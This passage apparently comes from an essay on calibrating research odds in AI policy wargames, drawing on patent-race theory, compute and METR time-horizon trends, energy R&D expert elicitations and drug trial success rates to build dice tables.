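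A new rival lowers a firm's chance of winning and makes the race end sooner. If the firm has paid everything in advance, only the lower chance matters, so a large investment is less attractive. If the firm pays as it goes, a shorter race also lowers its total cost, so it can afford to spend at a higher rate.

More competition can have very different effects on spending depending on whether firms pay for research once or as they go. Suppose a firm's hazard rate grows with the square root of its spending, the prize is fixed, and firms ignore interest and fixed costs. When the number of competing firms rises from two to four, each firm cuts its investment by 25 per cent if it pays once, but raises its running spending by 65 per cent if it pays as it goes.

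Classic *Axis & Allies* is closer to Lee and Wilde's model, because players buy new dice every turn until they succeed or give up. Some editions let a player who rolls no 6 keep the researchers and try again for free, which is closer to Loury's. Intelligence Rising also resembles Loury's model, since a team that recruits a researcher can roll that die every turn afterwards. Neither model fits Intelligence Rising exactly, because both assume that the first to succeed takes the whole prize, while several teams in the game can gain the same level. But wherever being first matters, the timing of payments gives players a reason to speed up or hold back, regardless of their views on AI. If players in an exercise respond to a new competitor by spending more, an analyst should check how the game charges for research before concluding that real laboratories would do the same.

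Loury also found that firms in a patent race invest more than is best for society, because each ignores how its own spending lowers the others' chances. Players could therefore all be better off if they agreed to spend less, even when the technology itself is harmless.

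## Can compute and capability trends set the thresholds?

Every dice rule depends on how often a typical investment should succeed in a typical turn, and that number has to come from outside the game. One possible source is the record of how fast AI has improved. Researchers track the computing power that goes into AI models and the length of the tasks the models can complete, and a designer can turn either series into odds. The examples below use a game of eight half-year turns, which covers four years.

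### A level for every tenfold gain

A scaling law is a formula that links the resources used to train a model to the errors the model makes. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, provided that the model and its training data grow too. The part of the error that training can remove, E, is proportional to C^(−b), where C is the computing power and b is a small number. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power removes about 11 per cent of E, and another tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of what is left. Because equal multiples of computing power remove equal shares of the remaining E, it makes sense to space levels by multiples, such as one level for every tenfold increase in computing power.

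The law covers only prediction error. No formula links that error to the ability to run a cyberattack or design a chip, so the designer still has to guess which ability goes with which tenfold gain.

Better algorithms also help, because they reach the same error with less computing power. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms range from threefold to sixfold. These have wide error margins because researchers have to infer efficiency by comparing models.

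At the low end, effective compute grows 15 times a year (5 × 3). That is 3.9 times per half-year turn, since 3.9 is the square root of 15. The number of turns that a tenfold gain takes is

log 10 / log 3.9 = 1.7

At the high end, growth is 30-fold a year, or 5.5-fold per turn, so a tenfold gain takes 1.4 turns. If each level requires a tenfold gain, a new level arrives every 1.4 to 1.7 turns. Rolling a six-sided die each turn and succeeding on a 3 or more gives an average wait of 1.5 turns, which is within that range. Doubling the estimate for algorithms shortens the wait by only a fifth, so the wide error in that estimate has a limited effect on the wait.

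Turn length has a larger effect. Over a two-year turn like those in Intelligence Rising, the same trends multiply effective compute by 225 to 900, or two to three tenfold gains. If a team can gain only one level on a project each turn, no dice rule can match that pace unless each level represents roughly a thousandfold gain, which would take 1.0 to 1.3 turns.

### From a threshold to odds

A hard threshold would make the level arrive at the same moment in every game, but nobody knows exactly how much effective compute an ability needs. It might take five times as much or twenty, rather than ten. A designer can represent this uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on a tenfold gain, so that fivefold and twentyfold gains are equally far from the centre.

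Let g be the number of tenfold gains per turn, which is 0.59 at the low end of the trend, and let s be the width (standard deviation) of the bell curve in the same units. A width of 0.3 means a factor of two either way, and 0.5 means a factor of about three. The chance that the level has arrived by the end of turn t is

F(t) = Φ((g × t − 1) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a standard function in any spreadsheet. Players roll every turn, though, so the designer needs the hazard rate for turn t:

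(F(t) − F(t − 1)) / (1 − F(t − 1))

This formula produces the following odds.

| Turn | Width 0.3 (factor of two) | Width 0.5 (factor of three) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 19% |
| 2 | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 95% |

On a 20-sided die, the wider curve gives roughly 4, 11, 17 and 19 winning numbers in successive turns. The odds rise as they would on a progress track, but players only need to consult one line of a table.

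The average wait with the narrower curve is 2.2 turns, half a turn longer than the trend implies, because a level that would arrive mid-turn is only awarded when the turn ends. The designer can correct for this by carrying surplus progress over to the next level or by moving the centre of the curve down a little.

The designer has to judge how wide to make the curve. It has to cover uncertainty about which gain brings the ability and about the trend itself. If one threshold is misplaced, only that level comes at the wrong time, but a wrong growth rate affects every level, and the error grows each turn.

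### Progress without bigger training runs

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. A rule that counted only training compute would have moved OpenAI backwards. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes gains during 2025 that came largely without larger training runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best systems' scores rose from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

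Effective compute includes better methods, so GPT-5 can be counted as a large algorithmic gain. But the efficiency figure is then calculated afterwards to fit the result, and a designer needs it beforehand. The multi-year average probably still holds, since a single model can fall below a trend without ending it. The timing of a particular level is much less certain, which is a good reason to choose the wider bell curve.

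Algorithmic progress may not keep a steady pace either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If effective compute in a game also grew 1.9 times as fast, a level that used to take 1.5 turns would take 0.8.

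Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be partly right, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

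Despite its faults, the compute method lets a designer estimate how much players slow research when they restrict or destroy each other's chips, which the task-length method can't do. If a treaty freezes training compute but leaves algorithms alone, effective compute grows only 3 to 6 times a year, and a tenfold gain takes 2.6 to 4.2 turns instead of 1.4 to 1.7. If missiles destroy half of a company's chips and its largest training run shrinks in proportion, the company loses 0.3 of a tenfold gain, which delays the next level by about half a turn. Such a rule would fit on a card. The method probably understates the effect of a freeze, since researchers need computers to test new algorithms. It may overstate the effect of the missiles, because a company could move chips from serving customers to training.

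### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR's time horizon measures what models can do, regardless of the resources used to build them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, mostly by paying people to attempt them. An AI model then attempts every task several times. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Task length here indicates difficulty, and a model that completes a two-hour task usually needs far less than two hours.

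The fitted curve is a soft threshold of the same kind as the bell curve above. If h is the model's time horizon and t the length of the task, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A β of 0.6 is close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which had a horizon of about 12 hours. With that value, a model succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 20 per cent of tasks ten times as long. Designers who find Φ awkward can use this formula for research rolls too, with only a pocket calculator.

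The 50 per cent success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, a second attempt would have ended the same way as the first. A game that lets players retry a hard job with an AI at the same odds after each failure will therefore make persistence look far more useful than it was for GPT-5.

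In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged collection of 228 tasks. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had 121 minutes, GPT-5 had 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. The estimated doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later. It is 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and credits it to the original plot, although METR's original figure was about seven months.

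A half-year has about 183 days, so dividing 183 by the doubling time gives the number of doublings per turn.

| Doubling time | Doublings per half-year turn | Growth over eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend from 2019) | 0.9 | About 170-fold |
| 131 days (trend from 2023) | 1.4 | About 2,300-fold |
| Four months | 1.5 | About 4,100-fold |
| 89 days (trend from 2024) | 2.1 | About 90,000-fold |

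A player would barely notice the difference between 0.9 and 2.1 doublings in the first turn. But by the end of the game, a model that started with a 12-hour horizon can do about a year of human work on the slowest trend and more than 500 years on the fastest. These numbers all come from one organisation's measurements of largely the same models.

A designer can use the table to define levels by task length, such as a working day (8 hours), a week (40), a month (167) and a year (2,000). The steps between these levels are 2.3, 2.1 and 3.6 doublings, which take 1.7, 1.5 and 2.6 turns at 1.4 doublings per turn. The bell curve works as before, with doublings in place of tenfold gains. With a width of one doubling, the chance of moving from the day level to the week level is 17 per cent in the first turn, 61 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third.

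### Which doubling time?

The figure from 2023 is the easiest to defend. METR's confidence interval for it is 107 to 161 days, which gives 1.1 to 1.7 doublings per turn and 540-fold to 13,000-fold growth over eight turns. That range is still enormous, but narrower than the table's. The 196-day figure gives a lot of weight to years when developers trained models differently, and it relies on older estimates for the three earliest models. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period and relies most on the newest models, which METR could measure least well.

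METR's measurements became less reliable because it had too few long tasks. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task was longer than 30 hours. If a model solves nearly every task, its results can't show whether it could do much longer ones. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the recent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a game with the four levels above, the week, month and year levels are all longer than 16 hours.

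METR also corrected a mistake in March. Its fitting method had included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is a third of a doubling, or about a quarter of a turn at 1.4 doublings per turn. Other reasonable choices had effects of a similar size. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, which is half a turn. Errors of this kind shift the whole timetable by a fixed amount, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows every turn. By the eighth turn the fastest and slowest trends are nine doublings apart.

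However, the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also add different amounts of difficulty at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 2023 models started in that flat range, so some of the speed in the trends from 2023 and 2024 may come from easy gains that are no longer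 available. That would favour a longer doubling time for a game that starts today. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time, so levels at a day, a week and a month are evenly spaced, as the table assumes, within the range of task lengths tested.

A designer may also use newer data from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November. The new collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially. The longer tasks should eventually narrow the choice between the rows of the table.

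### Whether the trend lasts

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly a careful extrapolation can go wrong. In January the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress seemed to be accelerating, Cotra, a researcher now at METR, raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. Weeks later Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", though she warns that the 12-hour estimate was very noisy. A game that relied on the same trend would have been out of date before many groups had played it.

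Extrapolating the exponential trend could just as easily underestimate progress. METR fits an exponential curve to AI time horizons because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the trend may not continue. There is an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI as capable as people at everything would have no longest task, so its time horizon would be infinite, which growth with a fixed doubling time can never reach. METR (2026) accepts this argument in a post on the limits of its measure, but shows that it does little to narrow the forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the parameter that controls how much faster than exponential the growth becomes moves the first AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there are few data for choosing its value.

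A bell curve around a single threshold, however wide, can't represent a disagreement of 22 years. A designer could instead write two or three timetables, each with its own doubling time, and pick one before play without telling the players. They then have to infer the pace of progress from events, much as real companies and governments do.

### What a doubling is worth

Designers are most likely to misuse task lengths when deciding what effect a new AI has after a player gains a level. METR's post points out that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. An AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Some jobs are only worth handing over if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with results that a program can check, whereas a months-long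 human project usually involves other people.

Horizons differ between kinds of work, too. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about four to five turns at 1.4 doublings per turn. A game with a single level called "one week of work" would give players automated office staff about two years early, assuming that both horizons grow at the same speed.

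Naam makes a stronger criticism by comparing benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their researchers' use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. He says extrapolated benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times longer, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap exists because an expert who knows the codebase finishes a METR task much faster than the contractors METR timed. Naam accepts this but thinks it accounts for no more than a factor of ten. For a game designer, the full gap equals between three and a half and four turns.

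OpenAI's own numbers complicate his claim about growth. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Putting METR's type of curve through the two points for each month gives a 50 per cent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is 1.2 doublings per half-year, inside the range in the table above. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grew on the same curves, from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, particularly for tasks much shorter than two hours, because each curve rests on only two points, and the mix of tasks may have changed over the seven months. But it suggests that the disagreement about pace is partly about reliability. AI may be improving on METR's schedule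 at tasks where being right half the time is enough, but much more slowly at work it has to do unsupervised. Levels that unlock unsupervised work, such as running a company's security, should therefore come later than levels that give researchers a useful assistant.

Some abilities have no trend to extrapolate. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Many games have a late level at which AI directs its own research, which depends on this kind of judgement. Designers can't calculate a doubling time from a starting score of zero, so they have to find the odds for that level elsewhere.

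### One trend, several players

METR's trend follows the best models that anybody has released. It describes the frontier, and a designer who gives those odds to each company in the game speeds up the frontier by accident. Suppose the trend implies a two-in-three chance of a new level each turn, and four companies roll separately at those odds. The chance that at least one succeeds is almost 99 per cent, so the frontier advances nearly every turn instead of every turn and a half. To keep the frontier on trend, each of the four equal companies should have a 24 per cent chance:

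1 − (1/3)^(1/4) = 0.24

With two companies the figure is 42 per cent. If the companies share one roll, each can keep the full two-in-three chance. The same trend can therefore justify odds of 24 or 67 per cent for the same investment, depending on whether the companies roll separately or together. Because the figure depends on the number of companies, a designer also has to decide whether overall progress slows when a company drops out.

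The trend also assumes growing budgets. Training compute rose about fivefold a year because companies kept buying more of it, so odds based on the trend apply to companies whose spending rises at the historical rate. In a game that gives each team the same income every turn, a player who spends all of it in effect gets the benefit of rising spending without paying for it. A player who spends nothing should fall behind the trend, and one who spends twice as much should beat it, but the trend can't show by how much because it reflects only what companies actually spent.

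## How much does extra spending raise the chance of success?

To learn how much a second or fourth researcher adds, a designer needs the odds of the same project at several budgets. The closest data come from energy research. Economists and engineers who study government research budgets have used structured surveys, called expert elicitations, to ask specialists for the probability that a technology will reach a stated goal if the government spends a small sum on it, and the probability if it spends a large one.

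### Three experts on organic solar cells

Baker, Chon and Keisler (2009), in *Advanced solar R&D*, elicited expert judgments on solar power and fed them into a model of the economy and the climate. The project's report, *Technical Report on Climate Change Technology R&D Portfolio Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2008), describes the procedure. Two or three specialists divided each field into competing technologies, listed the hurdles each technology faced, and defined success in observable terms. The team then surveyed three to six other experts from universities, national laboratories and companies, chosen for their range of opinions. It discussed common mistakes in judging probabilities with them by phone, asked for written reasons, and followed up with questions.

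One of the technologies was the purely organic solar cell, which uses cheap carbon-based materials but was not yet on sale. *Demand subsidies vs. R&D* (Nemet and Baker, 2008) reports the views of three experts, who considered a programme of $15 million a year for 10 years and one of $80 million a year for 15 years. A modest success meant a cell that converts 15 per cent of sunlight into electricity and lasts 30 years, while a major success meant one that converts 31 per cent and lasts 15 years.

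| Expert | Any success, $15m a year | Any success, $80m a year | Major success, $80m a year | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 59% | 9% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 27% | 76% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 0 |
| Average | 37% | 58% | 19% | 0.3 |

The exponent in the last column measures how strongly the hazard responds to money. If p is the chance of success over a whole programme, its total hazard is H = −ln(1 − p). Suppose that H grows in proportion to S^a, where S is total spending. Two budgets are then enough to find a, which economists call an elasticity:

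a = ln(H₂ / H₁) / ln(S₂ / S₁)

The larger programme costs $1.2 billion in total, eight times as much as the smaller one. Using the average answers, H rises from 0.46 to 0.88. This gives an exponent of 0.3, so doubling the spending raises the hazard by only 23 per cent. A dice pool with one die per researcher has an exponent of 1, so doubling the team doubles the hazard.

The experts' estimates varied widely around the average. Expert 2 thought the extra money would nearly triple the chance of success. Expert 3 thought it would leave the overall chance unchanged but raise the chance of a major success from zero to 8 per cent. All three gave a major success no chance on the small budget. Only a major success brought the cost of electricity down to the study's target of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour at any of the manufacturing costs it tabulated. The extra money could therefore matter very little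 or a great deal, depending on which level of success the government wanted. A dice table can represent this if it gives a large team some chance of jumping two levels, but not if it has only a single success number.

The exponent also depends on an assumption about time, because the larger programme was longer as well as better funded. If the chance of success is the same in every year of a programme, a 5.3-fold rise in annual spending raises the annual hazard only from 0.046 to 0.058. That gives an exponent of about 0.15, half the earlier figure, and two data points aren't enough to show which assumption is right.

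### Why the slope differs between projects

Most of the budgets that the experts proposed were small, often about $10 million a year for ten years. According to the technical report, they had thought about everybody they knew who worked on each technology and found few people. They felt that very large sums "would not buy a great deal of expertise, at least in the short run". This shortage is a reason for the flat slope, and it probably applies to AI as well, where laboratories compete for a limited number of experienced researchers. But it concerns the effect of spending more money, so it is less useful for judging what happens once a laboratory has hired more experts.

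Returns don't always diminish, even in the same set of elicitations. McJeon and Clarke (2012), in *R&D Investment Strategy for Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, give new inorganic solar cells a 17 per cent chance of success with $40 million and 43 per cent with $80 million. Doubling the money triples the hazard, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.6. A programme below some minimum size may not be able to pay for all the steps it needs. A dice pool that requires two successes in the same turn has a similar effect.

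McJeon and Clarke joined the estimates with straight lines and extended the lines beyond the experts' budgets. This is convenient for a model, but the line through the two inorganic estimates would reach certain success at about $170 million, which nobody had claimed. A designer takes the same risk by extending a table to larger teams than anyone has considered. Adding to the hazard and then converting it to a probability at least keeps the result below 100 per cent.

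The definition of the goal can matter more than the budget. In McJeon and Clarke's list, the modest organic cell has a 13 per cent chance and the major one 4 per cent, while the averages in Nemet and Baker's slides are 37 and 19 per cent. The budgets are the same after allowing for interest, but McJeon and Clarke also require that a square metre of cells cost no more than $50 to make, which probably explains most of the difference. The same problem arises in an AI game if one expert takes "an AI that can do a researcher's job" to mean a laboratory demonstration and another takes it to mean a product that costs less than a researcher's salary.

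### Combining experts who disagree

The technical report describes some experts as optimists who gave consistently high odds and others as pessimists who gave consistently low ones. The median answer was still close to the average, and the project's researchers thought a decision-maker in a hurry could reasonably use the average.

If a level has several hurdles, averaging the experts' odds before multiplying across hurdles can give a different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose a new AI needs a better training method and a supply of good data. An optimist gives each an 80 per cent chance and a pessimist gives each 20 per cent. Multiplying each expert's odds gives 64 and 4 per cent, which average 34. Averaging the experts first gives 50 per cent for each hurdle, which multiply to 25. Olaleye (2013), in *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities*, compared the two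 orders in theory, in simulations and on data from energy elicitations. He favours averaging first, because averaging last carries an optimist's or pessimist's bias through every hurdle and produces a systematic error, although it can by chance be more accurate in a particular case.

Larger collections of expert elicitations support the view that extra spending raises the chance of success, but they do not settle how much. *Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D*, by Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, combines work by groups at the University of Massachusetts, Harvard and FEEM, an Italian research institute, on nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, bioelectricity and biofuels. The experts generally expected decreasing returns to research, and they put the median fall in cost by 2030 at around 20 per cent for most technologies. Diaz Anadon, Bosetti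 and Chan use experts' answers to choose a research budget and also discuss how quickly returns fall.

*Quantifying the effects of expert selection* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) is the largest comparison, covering 215 experts in 19 elicitations. It found that a larger research budget lowered both the cost that experts thought most likely and the cost they expected after a breakthrough, by amounts that varied with the technology. The larger budget did not make the experts more confident, so the range around their estimates stayed about as wide. If AI researchers are similar, extra spending in a game should improve the average result without making it more predictable. The study also found that experts interviewed in person were more optimistic about the best case, and that academics were less confident than people in industry or government.

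### How such forecasts turned out

Experts' odds are only useful if they resemble what later happens. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of two kinds of simple model, one that lowers costs as production accumulates (Wright's law) and one that lowers them as time passes (Moore's law). It checked forecasts starting in various past years against costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the real cost more often than the experts' did, and their medians came closer to it. Every method underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. For 2030, the experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

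This is some evidence for setting a game's average pace from trends instead of interviews, and for widening experts' ranges. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) likewise note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident, and that real values fall outside their ranges too often. But Laura Diaz Anadon, one of Meng's co-authors, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that their study covered one period and a set of related technologies. If solar panels and batteries both surprised forecasters for the same reason, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. These results don't justify multiplying the odds in an AI game by a correction factor from the energy sector.

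The comparison also does not test the slope. A forecast of costs for a government spending $80 million a year can be checked only if some government spends about that much, and then nobody finds out what $15 million would have achieved. Researchers could test slopes by collecting forecasts for hundreds of projects and later comparing the well-funded projects with the poorly funded ones, provided that the funders had not simply given the most money to the best projects.

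### Returns to research, from microchips to AI software

Economists compare research effort with results over decades instead of asking for opinions. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the growth of various technologies by the number of researchers behind it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed for each doubling has risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that is an increase of roughly 15 per cent per doubling.

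A designer could copy this directly by making later levels require more research. A level that stands for a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, would need about 60 per cent more researchers than the previous level. The chip record doesn't show how much adding researchers this turn would help. Eighteen times the effort may have produced no extra speed because the remaining problems were harder, which would justify raising the requirements for later levels, or because more people working at once duplicated each other's work, which would justify a flatter dice table. Bloom and colleagues' headline measure treats every researcher as equally productive, so it attributes the whole decline to falling productivity.

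Researchers at Epoch AI (2024) made similar estimates for software. They estimated how many times a program's efficiency doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. The figure was below one for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records, and above one, with a wide margin of error, for computer vision. If the figure is 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten times the accumulated research. If it is 0.8, the same gain takes 18 times as much, and if it is 1.5, less than five times. Under any of these figures, a company that adds the same amount of research every turn takes longer to reach each tenfold gain than the one before. A progress track that requires three successes for every tenfold gain leaves out this slowdown.

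For AI, there is also a dispute over what counts as research effort. Laboratories hired more people and bought more chips in the same years, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether researchers can substitute for computing power. The paper finds that they can when it counts the total computing power available for research. When it uses the same data but allows for frontier experiments needing ever larger models, it finds that they can't, and that a laboratory needs both.

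These views lead to different rules. Take a company with four researchers and two units of computing power. If one can replace the other, the designer can add them up and give the company a die for every two units, which makes three dice. If the company needs both, the designer can give it as many dice as it has of the scarcer one, which makes two. A company that poaches researchers without having chips for them then gains no dice. A missile strike on half of the company's chips would cut its dice from two to one under this rule, but would remove only half a die under the additive rule. A compromise is to multiply the two numbers and take the square root, which gives 2.8 dice. The evidence for each of these rules is too weak for a designer to present the result to a policy adviser as a finding about data centres. It would be sensible to play the exercise under each of the first two rules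 and see whether the players' strategies change.

### Drugs, where thousands of attempts have ended

Success odds can be calibrated in drug development because companies test so many drugs. A candidate drug must pass three phases of trials in patients or volunteers, generally of increasing size, and then win regulatory approval. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed 406,038 entries of trial data on more than 21,000 compounds from January 2000 to October 2015. About 14 per cent of the development programmes that started phase 1 ended in approval. At that rate, about 140 of a thousand independent new programmes should succeed, with a standard deviation of about 11, so a badly wrong estimate would soon be easy to detect.

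Estimates of drug success rates vary by study and by year. Wong and colleagues put the rate for cancer drugs at 3.4 per cent, while earlier studies put it at 5.1 per cent. The rate fell to 1.7 per cent in 2012 and reached 8.3 per cent in 2015, so a game about cancer research that used one year's figure could be wrong by a factor of almost five for another year. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) replaced the figures for moving from phase 2 to phase 3, and some of those for moving from phase 3 to approval, because a formatting problem in Excel had put wrong numbers into two tables. Designers who want separate odds for each phase should use the corrected figures.

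The phases of drug development are a useful pattern for a game because a player can pay for one phase at a time and drop a project after a bad result, which a single roll for the whole level does not allow. However, drug data don't show how much extra spending raises the chance of success. Companies tend to spend most on the drugs they already expect to work, so a high success rate among expensive programmes would not show that the money caused the success.

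AI research has no comparable record, for several reasons that are unlikely to change soon. AI developers have no common definition of a capability level, whereas regulators decide whether a drug has succeeded. A laboratory can also abandon a training run without telling anyone, whereas companies must register many clinical trials, which leaves some record of the failures. There are also too few attempts. It takes about 65 independent attempts to distinguish a true success rate of one in three from one in two under the usual statistical standards. A few leading companies attempting a few levels would take many years to make that many attempts, and the attempts would not be independent because the companies copy each other's methods.

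### A corrected dice table

Using one of these elasticities in a game takes one line of arithmetic. Start from a team size at which the designer trusts the odds, perhaps because they match a trend. In the Intelligence Rising example the team has three researchers and, if one success is enough, a 70 per cent chance. The dice pool's hazard for three researchers is 3 × 0.405 = 1.216. With an exponent of a, the chance for n researchers is

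1 − exp(−1.216 × (n / 3)^a)

An exponent of 1 is equivalent to the dice pool. The table compares it with 0.7, based on the solar expert whose estimates rose most with spending, and 0.3, based on the average answers of all three solar experts. The last column converts the odds for an exponent of 0.3 into winning numbers on a 20-sided die.

| Researchers | Proportional returns (exponent 1) | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.3 | Winning numbers out of 20 |
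|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 12 |
| 2 | 56% | 60% | 66% | 13 |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 14 |
| 4 | 80% | 77% | 73% | 15 |
| 6 | 91% | 86% | 78% | 16 |
| 8 | 96% | 91% | 80% | 16 |

If the exponent is really 0.3, the proportional table is too harsh on small teams and too generous to large ones. It also overstates the value of most of the things players bargain over. Poaching a fourth researcher adds 10 percentage points to a team's odds in the proportional table but 3 in the corrected one. A treaty that cuts a team from six researchers to three lowers its odds by 21 points in the proportional table but 7 in the corrected one, so players would have much less to fear from signing, and the treaty would do much less to slow AI down. In a race without turns between laboratories of four researchers and two, the correction raises the smaller one's chance of winning from 33 to 45 per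 cent. The annual reading of the solar answers gives an exponent of 0.15, which would raise the odds only from 64 per cent for one researcher to 76 per cent for eight.

Under the flat table, three researchers gain an average of 1.75 levels a turn if each starts a separate project, but only 0.7 if they work together. Whether this is a loophole depends on why returns diminish. If researchers on the same project duplicate each other's work, they really would achieve more on three projects. If they are queuing for the same computers, splitting up wouldn't help, and the designer should calculate the hazard for the company's whole workforce and then divide it between the projects. Three researchers on three projects would then have a 33 per cent chance on each, the same as with ordinary dice.

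The exponent of 0.3 applies to money, but many games ask players to assign talent. Money bought so little in the solar survey partly because there were few experts to hire, and a unit of talent is an expert the company has already hired. A higher exponent, such as 0.7, is therefore easier to defend for talent, with the rest of the diminishing returns built into the price of recruitment. The overall exponent for money stays at 0.3 if eight times the budget hires only about 2.4 times as many researchers.

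## Do expert forecasts give usable odds?

Designers of an AI game have no trend to extend for some levels, such as AI that directs its own research or, on most definitions, AGI. Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms do provide plenty of forecasts for these levels. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think there is a 50 per cent chance the event will have happened. A designer has to turn that date into a chance per turn.

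### From a date to a chance per turn

If the hazard rate is constant, the conversion takes one line. Suppose the median is M years away. The chance that the level has still not arrived is a half after M years, a quarter after twice as long, and 0.5^(t/M) after t years. In a turn that lasts d years, the level therefore arrives with a probability of

p = 1 − 0.5^(d/M)

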